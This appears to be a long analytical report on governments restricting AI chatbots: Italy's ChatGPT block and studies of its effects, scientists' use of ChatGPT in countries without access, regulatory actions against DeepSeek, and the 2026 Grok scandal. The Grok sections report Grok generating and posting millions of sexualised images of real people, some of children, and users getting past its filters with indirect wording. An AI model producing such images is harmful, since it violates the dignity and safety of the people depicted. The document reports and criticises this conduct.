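A year later, the two economists replaced their paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They studied more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison countries, and compared 27–30 March with 3–6 April. They also switched their main measure from releases to whether a user did any productive work on a given day and how often project owners accepted the user's proposed code changes.

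The overall fall in output had disappeared, and Italians as a group produced about as much as before, although they closed fewer "issues" (reports of bugs and other problems). Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. They were nearly 10% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their work. The rise in accepted work survived a statistical correction for testing many outcomes at once, but the evidence for the rise in quantity became weak. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT may have slowed novices down with mistakes they could not easily spot, or simply distracted them.

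Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it, and matched Italians with similar users elsewhere. They measured productivity by adding up the projects a user started, the changes they made to code and the changes they proposed to other people's projects. Productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% during the block and then returned to its earlier level. The newest quarter of users had the largest fall, 15.2%, while more experienced users showed no significant change.

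Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the short period studied in the 2024 paper, since software takes weeks to write and test. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also found a fall of 8.7% in the first week, which includes the same four days. The studies also differ in how they define experience, which comparison countries they use and what they measure. Nobody has shown which of these differences matters, so it is still unclear whether losing ChatGPT in 2023 helped or hurt inexperienced programmers.

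The two papers give different accounts of what else Italians could have used during the block. The 2024 paper says that the rival chatbots Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues are more convincing, because they give launch dates showing that Bard reached the European Union in July 2023 and Claude reached Europe in May 2024, well after the block. They also checked whether programmers had switched to GitHub Copilot. If many had, the block should have done less harm to projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported, but the effects on those projects were similar to the effects on projects in other languages.

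### Why evasion makes the measured effect too small

All three papers treat everyone in Italy as having lost ChatGPT. Anyone who kept using it through a VPN is still counted among the people affected, and this pulls the average towards zero. If the people who evade a block lose nothing by it, then:

measured effect = true effect of losing the service × share of users who really lost it

If losing ChatGPT reduces a programmer's output by 10%, but 40% of programmers keep using it through a VPN, the average fall is only 6%. Including programmers who never used ChatGPT makes the average smaller still.

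Bonabi and colleagues tried to limit the problem by looking at the first week separately, assuming that few people would have had time to set up a VPN. They found a fall of 8.7% that week, compared with 6.4% for the whole block, which is consistent with evasion spreading over time. But the difference is well within the margin of error, and search interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day, which casts doubt on the assumption. Guides to getting around the block also appeared online. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers prohibit VPNs and Tor on work devices, so evasion may have been more common at home than in the office.

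Evasion can also make a block's measured effect look larger for a short time, because people lose working hours while they look for a VPN. Kreitmeir and Raschky originally explained the early fall in releases this way. If they were right, part of the fall came from time spent getting around the block rather than from doing without ChatGPT.

Published estimates of ChatGPT's value to programmers are probably too low because some people evaded the block, so economists measuring that value need to correct for evasion. A government assessing what its block did has less to correct, because the people who evaded it are part of the result.

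### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks, but OpenAI has withheld it from some countries for much longer. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it excluded China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. To open an account, users needed an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country. China also imposed its own restrictions.

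*Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) tested whether this kept ChatGPT out of scientific writing. The study used preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before a journal accepts them. Its data ran to March 2024 and included about 234,000 biology and medicine preprints from the servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, and a sample of about 106,000 from arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing.

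To detect ChatGPT use, the researchers had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before it existed, then trained a program to tell the originals from the polished versions. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, used some words, such as "delve" and "intricate", far more often than scientists did. In tests on abstracts it had not seen, the program was right about 97% of the time in biology and medicine and 94% on arXiv. It wrongly flagged 2% to 4.5% of abstracts written before ChatGPT's release. On arXiv, these errors were more common for countries with access to ChatGPT, so they don't explain the higher rates of ChatGPT use found in countries without access.

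The researchers used old versions of OpenAI's list of supported countries to determine who had access. China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia and Iran had no access throughout the study. Ukraine gained access in February 2023, Saudi Arabia in August, and Egypt, Vietnam and Cameroon in November. The researchers counted Italy as restricted during its four-week block. They counted a preprint as restricted only if none of its authors had legal access, and more than 80% of the restricted preprints came from China.

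By August 2023, the program detected ChatGPT in about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with access. Over the whole period, after adjusting for subject and month, the rate in restricted countries was 7.9 percentage points higher in biology and medicine and 2.2 points higher on arXiv. Bao and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were ineffective in science. They point to a trade that quickly developed to supply people in restricted countries with ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and proxy servers to relay their requests.

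The data show that the restrictions did not keep use low. It is harder to tell whether they reduced it, because nobody can observe how much Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT if OpenAI had offered it in China. Scientists who write in a second language have more to gain from a program that polishes English, so without the restrictions the rate in China might have been 30% instead of 22%.

Bao and colleagues tried to answer this objection by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Use was again higher in the restricted countries, by 2.2 points. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since these countries still differ in how well their scientists write English and how hard their universities push them to publish. Following one country as its access changed would be a better test. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Vietnam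 all gained access during the study, but almost all the restricted preprints came from China, Russia and Iran, which did not.

The scientists may also have been using a different AI model, so the researchers looked separately at the period before 6 February 2023, when ChatGPT was the only major chatbot open to the public. In those first two months, scientists in restricted countries used it at the same rate as those elsewhere in biology and medicine. On arXiv their rate was 2.1 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. However, when the researchers classified each preprint by its first or last author's country, the arXiv gap grew to between 2.5 and 2.9 points and became statistically significant. This suggests that the restrictions delayed some scientists for a few months, until ways around them became common. The later gap in China's favour is unlikely to come from a legal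 Chinese rival, because it appeared before Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the general public at the end of August 2023.

Scientists are also unusual users because they have strong reasons to publish in English, and many can set up a workaround or have a colleague who can. One account can serve a whole laboratory, and the study counts abstracts, not people. Bao and colleagues cite research on digital piracy suggesting that bans may discourage casual users even when they fail to stop professionals. The 22% rate among Chinese preprints is therefore a poor guide to how many people in China used ChatGPT for everyday tasks such as planning a holiday or getting help with homework.

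These rates describe 2023 and early 2024, and two later changes could have altered them. OpenAI took further steps in July 2024 to cut off API traffic from countries it does not serve, which threatened the resellers that many users depended on. Chinese scientists also needed ChatGPT less once they could legally use domestic chatbots, so its use in China may have fallen while their use of AI continued to grow. The same detection program could not show whether the rates changed, because its makers trained it to recognise the style of GPT-3.5.

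## The DeepSeek app in Italy, South Korea and Germany

When the Garante acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI closed the service to users in Italy. In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against DeepSeek, a Chinese company, but DeepSeek kept its website available there.

DeepSeek was founded in Hangzhou in 2023 and released its chatbot app worldwide on 15 January 2025. It launched its R1 model later that month, and within days the free app had passed ChatGPT to reach the top of Apple's American app store, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of how regulators responded. DeepSeek disclosed in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. The company had no office outside China and reportedly had fewer than 200 employees.

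### Italy's order of January 2025

The Garante wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January, asking which personal data it collected, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to. It said that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

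DeepSeek removed the app itself, before any order. When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app had gone from both Apple's and Google's stores. The website still worked, however, and existing users could log in (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025). DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, but it attributed this to large-scale attacks on its service.

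The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was plainly offering its service to people in Italy. The GDPR covers companies outside the European Union that do this, so it rejected the claim that the law did not apply. It found that DeepSeek had failed to answer its main questions, had an inadequate privacy policy available only in English, stored data in China without the required safeguards, and had not appointed a representative in the EU. It prohibited DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy, starting as soon as the company received the order. Unlike the temporary order against OpenAI, this one imposed a "definitive limitation" with no end date, although the investigation continued.

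The order covered every channel that DeepSeek itself ran: the app, the website and related services. Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, an article in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, explains why the service stayed available. Italian law requires internet providers to block sites for illegal betting and pirated football, but no such law covers breaches of privacy. The Garante could only point out the offence in a letter to an association of internet providers, which does not include the largest companies. The association said it was open to discussion, but its members blocked nothing.

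The order also carried a threat of fines and criminal penalties, which are hard to enforce against a company with no office in Europe. Christakis and Raj found that the order was still in force a year later. The Garante told Il Sole 24 Ore that it could not enforce its decisions without a way to block illegal services, and it was considering asking Parliament for that power.

### A consumer settlement alongside the ban

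On 2 April 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a separate case. It objected that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough about hallucinations, which are false or invented statements in a model's answers. The existing notice read "Generated by AI, for reference only" and appeared in English even to people writing in Italian.

The authority closed the case on 16 December without finding an infringement, after DeepSeek made a set of promises (AGCM, 2025). DeepSeek promised to display a permanent notice in Italian telling users always to check the answers, with similar notices on the registration page and in answers about sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It also promised to translate its terms of use into Italian, show that version by default to anyone with an Italian IP address, and reduce the number of hallucinations.

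DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out these promises, which have no end date. If DeepSeek breaks them, AGCM can fine it up to €10 million and, for repeated breaches, suspend its business for up to 30 days.

The Garante had prohibited DeepSeek from handling Italians' data, while AGCM had obtained a clearer registration page for them. The two decisions can coexist because the authorities apply different laws. The Garante decides whether DeepSeek may process personal data, and AGCM decides whether companies mislead consumers. AGCM's settlement sets out what DeepSeek must tell Italian users, but it neither lifts the Garante's order nor permits DeepSeek to process their data.

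DeepSeek could probably comply with both the Garante's order and its promise to AGCM by refusing all users in Italy, since it would then have no users there to warn. If it continues to serve Italians and shows them the new notices, it keeps its promise to AGCM but still breaches the Garante's order.

The settlement weakens DeepSeek's original defence. DeepSeek had said it had no plans to enter the Italian market, but it has now agreed to produce what AGCM called the first national version of its website. To keep its promise about Italian IP addresses, it must also identify which visitors are in Italy. That is the main step in geo-blocking them, so DeepSeek could close the website to most people in Italy.

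A third Italian authority, the communications regulator, may yet become involved. It enforces the EU's Digital Services Act, and the Garante had hoped for its help. When AGCM asked for its opinion, the regulator replied that DeepSeek worked like a search engine and therefore came under the Act. AGCM disagreed, but the regulator reserved the right to act on its own.

### South Korea's suspension of downloads

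South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, first contacted DeepSeek by email because the company had no representative in the country. DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken Korean privacy law into account when it launched worldwide. The commission expected the corrections to take a long time and recommended that DeepSeek suspend its service until it had made them, according to Fortune's *China’s DeepSeek is no longer on South Korea’s app stores* (2025). DeepSeek agreed and removed the app from Korean stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February.

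Only new downloads stopped, although officials spoke of suspending the service. The Asia Business Daily reported that, according to the commission, the measure did not restrict people who already had the app or used the website. The commission advised them not to type personal information into the chatbot. DeepSeek had withdrawn its app from the Italian stores in much the same way two weeks earlier, although The Korea Times (2025) reported that the commission believed the Korean suspension was the company's first voluntary one.

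The commission reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without asking users or telling them. One of these companies, ByteDance subsidiary Volcano, received the text users typed into the chatbot. ByteDance also owns TikTok. DeepSeek said it used Volcano for security and to improve the app, but the commission considered it unnecessary to send the text itself. The data of about 1.5 million Koreans may have gone abroad, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

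By then DeepSeek had already made most of the changes that the commission wanted.

| Date in 2025 | What DeepSeek did in South Korea |
|---|---|
| February | Appointed local representatives |
| 17 March | Let users refuse the use of their prompts for training |
| 28 March | Gave the commission a privacy policy in Korean, including how and when it destroys data |
| 10 April | Stopped sending prompts to Volcano |
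| By 24 April | Added age checks and repaired known security flaws |
| 28 April | Published its revised policy and returned to both app stores |

The suspension lasted a little over ten weeks. The commission had also made the important demand that DeepSeek delete the prompts already sent to Volcano, but when the suspension ended, an official said the commission could not yet confirm the deletion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

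The commission kept some authority over DeepSeek after the app returned. Because DeepSeek had accepted the recommendations, they had the force of a binding order. The company had to report on its compliance within 60 days, and the commission planned at least two inspections a year. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

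The delisting did not affect existing users, so DeepSeek could keep sending their prompts to Volcano until 10 April, nearly eight weeks after new downloads ended.

### What happened to Korean user numbers

The research firm Wiseapp Retail estimated that DeepSeek had about 1.2 million users in South Korea in late January 2025, second only to ChatGPT among chatbots, according to The Express Tribune's *South Korea halts new downloads of DeepSeek over privacy concerns*. Wiseapp estimated how many people were using the app at one time, whereas the later figure of 1.5 million covers everyone whose data may have gone abroad, so the difference does not show that use grew during the suspension.

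There appears to be no comparable public estimate for the period after downloads resumed, so the effect of the suspension on use is unknown. Even a lower figure would not show that the suspension reduced use, because DeepSeek also lost popularity where no regulator had intervened. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate* reports that by July 2025 DeepSeek's average monthly downloads had fallen by more than 72% from about 81 million in the first quarter. The article links the decline to the late arrival of DeepSeek's next model and to complaints about quality.

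The suspension may also have come too late to affect many people. The app had been available in South Korea for a month, including the weeks when it was in the news every day, and many curious Koreans had probably installed it by then.

### Why South Korea obtained more than Italy

Christakis and Raj suggest three reasons why DeepSeek cooperated more fully in South Korea:

- The Korean commission had a record of severe penalties. In a case involving the payment service Kakao Pay, it had ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data.
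- South Korea has stricter rules on local representatives, which make a foreign company easier to hold to account.
- South Korea may have been a more valuable market to DeepSeek than any single European country.

The second reason is the weakest, because South Korea strengthened those rules only in April 2025, after DeepSeek had appointed its representatives and made most of its changes. The third is plausible, but DeepSeek has not explained its decisions.

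DeepSeek made some changes in Europe. Two weeks after the Italian order, it published a new privacy policy with a section for European users. In May, Greece's data protection authority ordered the company to appoint a representative in the EU, and it did so within a week. But Christakis and Raj note that Europeans still lacked the option, available to users in South Korea, to keep their prompts out of training.

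The Greek case suggests that whether a company complies depends on what the regulator demands as well as on its power to enforce the demand. Appointing a representative is cheap and easy to check, and it doesn't require a company to change its product. The Korean demands were larger, but DeepSeek had a list of them and could expect to return to the stores once it had dealt with them. The Garante gave OpenAI a similar list in 2023. In Italy, DeepSeek began by denying that the Garante had any authority over it, which left little to negotiate. It had also already given up the Italian stores, so the Garante had little to offer in return for cooperation.

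### Germany's notices to Apple and Google

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, wrote to DeepSeek on 6 May 2025, asking it to remove its app from the German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these. Kamp could have fined the company but decided not to, because a fine would be unenforceable in China, according to The Edge Singapore (2025).

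On 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) announced that it had instead reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act. Some news coverage made this sound like a command. JURIST's *Germany data commissioner orders Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek* (2025) did so in its headline, although the article explained that the companies would decide whether to remove the app.

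Article 16 requires services that host other people's content to let anyone report material they believe is illegal. The service must examine the report and decide what to do, but need not agree with the sender. A regulator that sends such a report uses the same procedure as a member of the public. Orders from courts and authorities fall under a separate article of the Act.

A notice can still put pressure on a company, because under the Act a hosting service can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and leaves it up. A notice counts as knowledge only if a careful company could recognise that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. That test is easy to meet for an app that openly sells stolen passwords, but much harder for one that may breach the rules on international data transfers.

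Lawyers disagree about whether DeepSeek breached the rule the commissioner cited. Christakis and Raj point to guidance from the EU's data protection board, under which a foreign company that collects data directly from Europeans is not making a "transfer" in the legal sense. On that reading, DeepSeek might have broken other parts of the GDPR but not the rules on transfers. The commissioner could answer that DeepSeek also passes the data on to other Chinese companies that process it on DeepSeek's behalf.

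By using Article 16, the commissioner left Apple and Google to settle this argument. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether the two companies should judge complicated privacy disputes. It also warns that non-binding notices could make an app "illegal" in one EU country while it remains acceptable in another.

By August, Google had said it did not intend to remove the app and Apple had not replied, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Both companies eventually refused. The commissioner's annual report for 2025, the *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*, says the office would next complain to them under Article 20 of the Act, which requires platforms to reconsider such decisions. If that failed, the office could go to an independent dispute-settlement body under Article 21, whose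 decisions are not binding, so the app could stay in the stores even if the commissioner won.

The app was still in Apple's and Google's German stores in January 2026. The annual report appears to be the latest official account of the dispute, and nothing published since suggests that either company has changed its position.

### The channels that stayed open

The table shows which routes to DeepSeek remained available under each measure.

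| Country and period | New download from a store | Installed app | Website | Programming interface | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, after the order of 30 January 2025 | Closed by DeepSeek | Open despite the order | Open despite the order | No known block | Open |
| South Korea, 15 February to 28 April 2025 | Closed by DeepSeek | Open | Open | No known block | Open |
| South Korea, after 28 April 2025 | Open | Open | Open | No known block | Open |
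| Germany, after the notices of 27 June 2025 | Open | Open | Open | No known block | Open |

The entries for the programming interface are less certain than the others, because none of the three authorities took separate action against it. The Italian order is worded broadly enough to cover it when DeepSeek processes the data of people in Italy, but South Korea's suspension and Germany's notices concerned the app in app stores.

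None of the three measures covered the model weights. Someone who downloads a DeepSeek model and runs it on their own computer doesn't send their questions to the company, so an order about DeepSeek's handling of personal data doesn't affect them. A firm that runs the model for its own customers is itself responsible for their data, and the Garante would have to pursue that firm separately.

The two delistings inconvenienced new users more than they excluded them, because the website was still open. Italians who have lost the app since January 2025, for instance by replacing their phones, can still log in to their accounts on the website.

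Christakis and Raj conclude that investigations, security warnings and bans on government and company devices together helped keep DeepSeek's market share low in Europe and North America. They rely on estimates by Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek. App-store removals can explain little of the low share, since DeepSeek stayed available in Germany's app stores. Europeans also had several well-known alternatives, and many might have ignored DeepSeek even if no regulator had acted.

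## Grok in January 2026, blocked by three countries and warned by Apple

In January 2026, users of X, the social network owned by xAI, were asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress real people in photographs, and Grok was posting the results publicly. Governments objected to these images, whereas the privacy regulators who acted against DeepSeek had objected to its handling of personal data. Within a month, three countries had blocked Grok and then restored access, and Apple had privately threatened to remove it from the App Store.

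### What Grok produced

Grok has an account on X that answers other users' posts. Someone could ask it to put the woman in a photo into a bikini, and the account would publish the altered picture. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that interest surged on 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. In the nine days to 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

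The newspaper used two AI models to examine 525,000 of these images. One model picked out pictures containing women, and the other judged whether the pictures were sexual. The newspaper then checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, gave a higher estimate of about 3 million. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January, judged 65% sexualised, and applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Because the count is so small, chance alone could make that figure about a fifth too high or too low.

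CCDH's total is larger partly because it included men and children and covered two more days. Its definition was also broad, counting people in underwear or swimwear. Neither estimate shows how many of the people pictured had consented. Both cover only what Grok posted on X and leave out images that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

### The three national blocks

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, according to Newswav's *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups*. X replied on 7 and 9 January, mostly by describing how users could report bad images. The regulator told the news agency Bernama that this did not address the risks in the tool's design.

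Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on Saturday 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). The Philippines announced a block on 15 January. Authorities in all three countries presented their blocks as "conditional and corrective", in the words of Trajano (2026) in *Grok*, a commentary from a Singapore research institute. They would restore access once X and xAI obeyed local law and built in stronger safeguards.

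| Country | Blocked | Restored | What the authorities said they had received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February, conditionally | A written commitment from X |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | Additional safety measures, discussed with X on 21 January |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | An explanation and corrective action from X |

Wong's *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures* (2026) gives the Malaysian dates, and ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) gives the Philippine ones. Both governments said they had confirmed the new safeguards before restoring access. A Philippine cybercrime official said his agency had checked them and was satisfied, but gave no details of the test.

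Indonesia relied more on promises. Indonesian National Police's *Ministry Normalizes Grok AI Access Following X Corp's Compliance Commitment* (2026) lists technical safeguards, restricted access to high-risk features and tighter internal policies. The details stayed private, according to IBTimes UK's *Indonesia is Able to Use Grok Again*, so outsiders can't tell whether X promised Indonesia anything beyond what it had already announced worldwide. The Jakarta Post (2026) quoted a senior official, Alexander Sabar, calling the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process". The ministry could suspend Grok again if it found violations, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026).

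### How Grok stayed within reach

The MCMC told internet providers to restrict Grok on the web and mobile devices, and the Philippine government also gave its order to internet providers, as The Edge Singapore reported. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Operational in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026) describes the Malaysian and Indonesian blocks as DNS-based, which meant users could avoid them with a VPN or by changing their DNS settings. It also mentions reports that Indonesia had blocked only the app and left Grok's website open.

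A larger gap was that Malaysians could probably still use Grok through its account on X, unless X switched the account off for them. Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, told Bernama that the restriction applied to Grok and not to the rest of X, but the images that had caused the scandal were appearing on X through that account. Internet providers can't easily distinguish requests to the account from other activity on X, because X's traffic is encrypted.

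eWeek quotes a reply in which Grok's account told a user that it was "still here" and that Malaysia's DNS block was "pretty lightweight". A chatbot is a poor witness to how a network is configured. The reply shows that the account was active during the block, but not where the user was. eWeek gives no measurements of the kind that OONI's volunteers collected during India's Telegram block, and no count of the people who got through.

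### Why a weak block could still win concessions

Even a block that users can get around can hurt a company if other governments copy it. The Philippine authorities cited the earlier action by Indonesia and Malaysia when they explained their decision. Regulators in larger markets were also considering measures. On 12 January the British media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation that could end in a fine of up to 10% of X's qualifying worldwide revenue or a court order blocking the site. X had good reason to show those regulators that it could settle a dispute quickly.

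The social network X could also plausibly have been blocked next. Malaysia had restricted only Grok, but Fahmi said he had asked for legal action to be considered and that the length of the restriction would depend on X's compliance. Trajano notes that all three governments had already blocked or restricted online services over pornography, gambling or illegal sales, so they had the laws and the technical means to act quickly.

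The concessions also required little of X, because it could offer governments a change it had already made. On 14 January, before any of the three countries restored access, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, anywhere in the world. This helps explain why the disputes ended so quickly, and makes the blocks look less important as a cause of the change.

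An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought governments were becoming "less willing to tolerate a release-first, fix-later approach". Trajano broadly welcomed the blocks but warned that separate national bans could push harmful material into less regulated places and leave people in countries with weaker rules unprotected.

### The senators' request and Apple's warning

On 9 January, the day before Indonesia's block, the US senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores until Musk dealt with the images. They had no power to order this, but they argued in *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, published by Wyden's office, that both stores' rules already prohibited such content. They added that inaction would undermine the companies' claim, made in public and in court, that their stores are safer than downloading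 apps directly. They contrasted this inaction with how quickly the companies had removed apps that let users report immigration raids, such as ICEBlock.

X had limited Grok's image tools to paying users the night before. Wyden complained that X was merely making some people pay to produce the images, according to The Record's *Lawmakers call on app stores to remove Grok, X over sexualized deepfakes*. On 14 January, 28 organisations wrote to Google's chief executive with a similar request. Their letter, UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women's Rights Organizations* (2026), argued that the images were criminal and broke Google Play's policy on restricted content.

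Apple said nothing in public. It answered the senators privately on 30 January, and the letter became known only in April, when NBC News obtained a copy. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* and The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describe what Apple told them:

1. After receiving complaints and seeing the news coverage, Apple found both X and Grok in breach of its guidelines. It told the developers to produce a plan for better content moderation.
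2. The developers submitted an update to Grok. Apple rejected it because the changes "didn't go far enough".
3. The developers sent new versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok had not. It rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app.
4. After further changes, Apple concluded that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it.

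Apple went beyond ordinary app review by using its control over updates to demand better moderation of a service that runs on xAI's servers. In Kraakman's terms, it acted as a chaperone as well as a bouncer. But rejecting an update doesn't remove the existing version from the store, so new users could still download Grok throughout the dispute. xAI could also loosen the filters again after Apple had approved the app.

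Google left Grok in its store. It had not publicly responded to the senators when iDrop News published *The Grok-Apple Standoff*. It may have pressed xAI privately, as Apple did, but no evidence of this has come to light. Both stores still carried Grok on 3 December 2026, according to *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026). Sherman directs campaigns at UltraViolet, the women's rights group that published the 28 organisations' letter.

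### Which pressure changed Grok

The evidence doesn't fully support the claim in MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* that Apple was "the instigator of the changes". The published extracts from Apple's letter don't show when Apple first contacted the developers or when it rejected each update. Apple also had a reason to emphasise its own part, because it was writing to senators who had accused it of doing nothing.

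| Change | Date | Pressure known to have come first |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's image tools on X limited to paying users | 8 January | Public anger; Malaysia's notices |
| Grok's account on X stops editing real people into revealing clothes | 14 January | The above, plus the senators' letter, the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks and Ofcom's investigation |
| Changes to the Grok app that satisfied Apple | By 30 January | All of the above, plus the Philippine block, Malaysia's talks with X and Apple's two rejections |

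The paywall of 8 January significantly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues. The paywall came before any country had blocked Grok and before the senators wrote, so neither can have caused it. Apple may already have been in contact with the developers, but the Malaysian authorities were too, and the scandal was widely reported.

X's announcement of 14 January could have been a response to almost anyone. But at about the same time, xAI said it would prevent Grok from generating such images where they are illegal, which suggests that this part of the response was aimed at governments. Regulators and ministers had reason to ask for a restriction that depended on national law, and Britain had just said it would criminalise tools for creating nude images without consent. Apple had no obvious reason to ask for one, since it had found the apps in breach of its own guidelines.

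Apple can most plausibly take credit for the changes to the separate Grok app. X's new restriction covered only Grok's account on the social network. On 22 January, Conger and colleagues reported that the app and website still let people generate sexual content in private. Eight days later, Apple told the senators that the Grok app had improved enough to pass. If both accounts are right, xAI probably tightened the app's restrictions between those dates. Apple is the only party known to have rejected the app specifically. Alternatively, Apple may have approved the app earlier, using a lower standard than the reporters did.

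The app also faced other pressure during those days. Malaysia's restriction covered it too, Indonesia was still blocking Grok, and the European Union opened an investigation in late January. Apple's threat probably contributed to the changes in the app, but public anger probably explains more of the early changes on X than Apple's threat does. Estimating their effects more precisely would require xAI's internal records.

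### Whether the limits held

The restrictions partly worked. A week after the January announcement, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account was ignoring most requests to put women in bikinis but would still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

NBC News looked again in April and found dozens of sexual images and videos of real people that users had posted on X over the previous month. There were far fewer than in January, and none included obvious photos of children. Grok seemed to refuse explicit requests to undress someone, but users could get similar results by asking for towels, sports bras or a skintight Spider-Woman costume, or by telling Grok to swap the clothes between two photos. iDrop News argues that the volume fell mainly because the novelty had worn off. It offers no figures, and the immediate drop after the paywall suggests that the restrictions had at least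 some effect.

In June, WIRED reported much the same problem with Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) summarises the findings, which included dozens of sexualised pictures and videos of celebrities and of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, some stylised and others resembling photographs. Users had learned to describe a scene indirectly instead of asking for nudity. Some of the material disappeared after WIRED asked about it. Canada's privacy commissioner said in preliminary findings published around that time that xAI might have broken federal law by launching without adequate protections, and that there was still no evidence the new limits worked.

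These later checks can't show how much the problem shrank. Reporters looked for failures and found them, which shows that people could get around the filters but not how often they did. Repeating CCDH's random sample would give a much better answer, but no one seems to have done this.

xAI has put some of the blame on its users. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. American states have pursued the company instead. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and now xAI's owner, over Grok's sexualised images in late November, according to Sherman.

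### The argument over Apple's private threat

iDrop News accuses Apple of selective enforcement. Apple had removed ICEBlock, a small developer's app, without a court order and on its own judgment that the app might cause harm. Grok was producing sexual images of children, a much plainer breach of Apple's rules, and it got a private warning and several chances to fix the problem. The comparison doesn't prove that Musk's wealth or influence swayed Apple, since Apple may simply have thought that xAI could repair Grok. But it had set a low bar for harm in the earlier case and then did not apply it to a much more powerful company.

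Secrecy made this harder to judge. For about two months after the dispute ended, the public did not know Apple had found that the two apps broke its rules. Parents deciding whether to let a child install Grok could have used that information. Other developers still can't see what Apple required of xAI, and nobody outside the two companies can check what "substantially improved" meant. NBC's findings in April suggest the standard was not especially high. Tusikov worried about the same lack of accountability in agreements between governments and internet companies.

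In Apple's defence, threatening to remove Grok may have achieved more than removing it would have. Removal would have stopped new downloads on iPhones but left every other route to Grok open and the model unchanged. A change on xAI's servers could reach everyone using Grok, including people without Apple devices. Apple also kept its leverage while removal was still only a threat. After a removal, xAI might have decided that it could manage without the store, as DeepSeek apparently did in Italy.

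That defence is strongest against a permanent removal, but the senators had asked only for the apps to be removed until X fixed the problem. A temporary removal can also produce changes, as DeepSeek's did in South Korea. Suspending Grok would at least have stopped new users from downloading the app on iPhones during the weeks when Apple considered it in breach.

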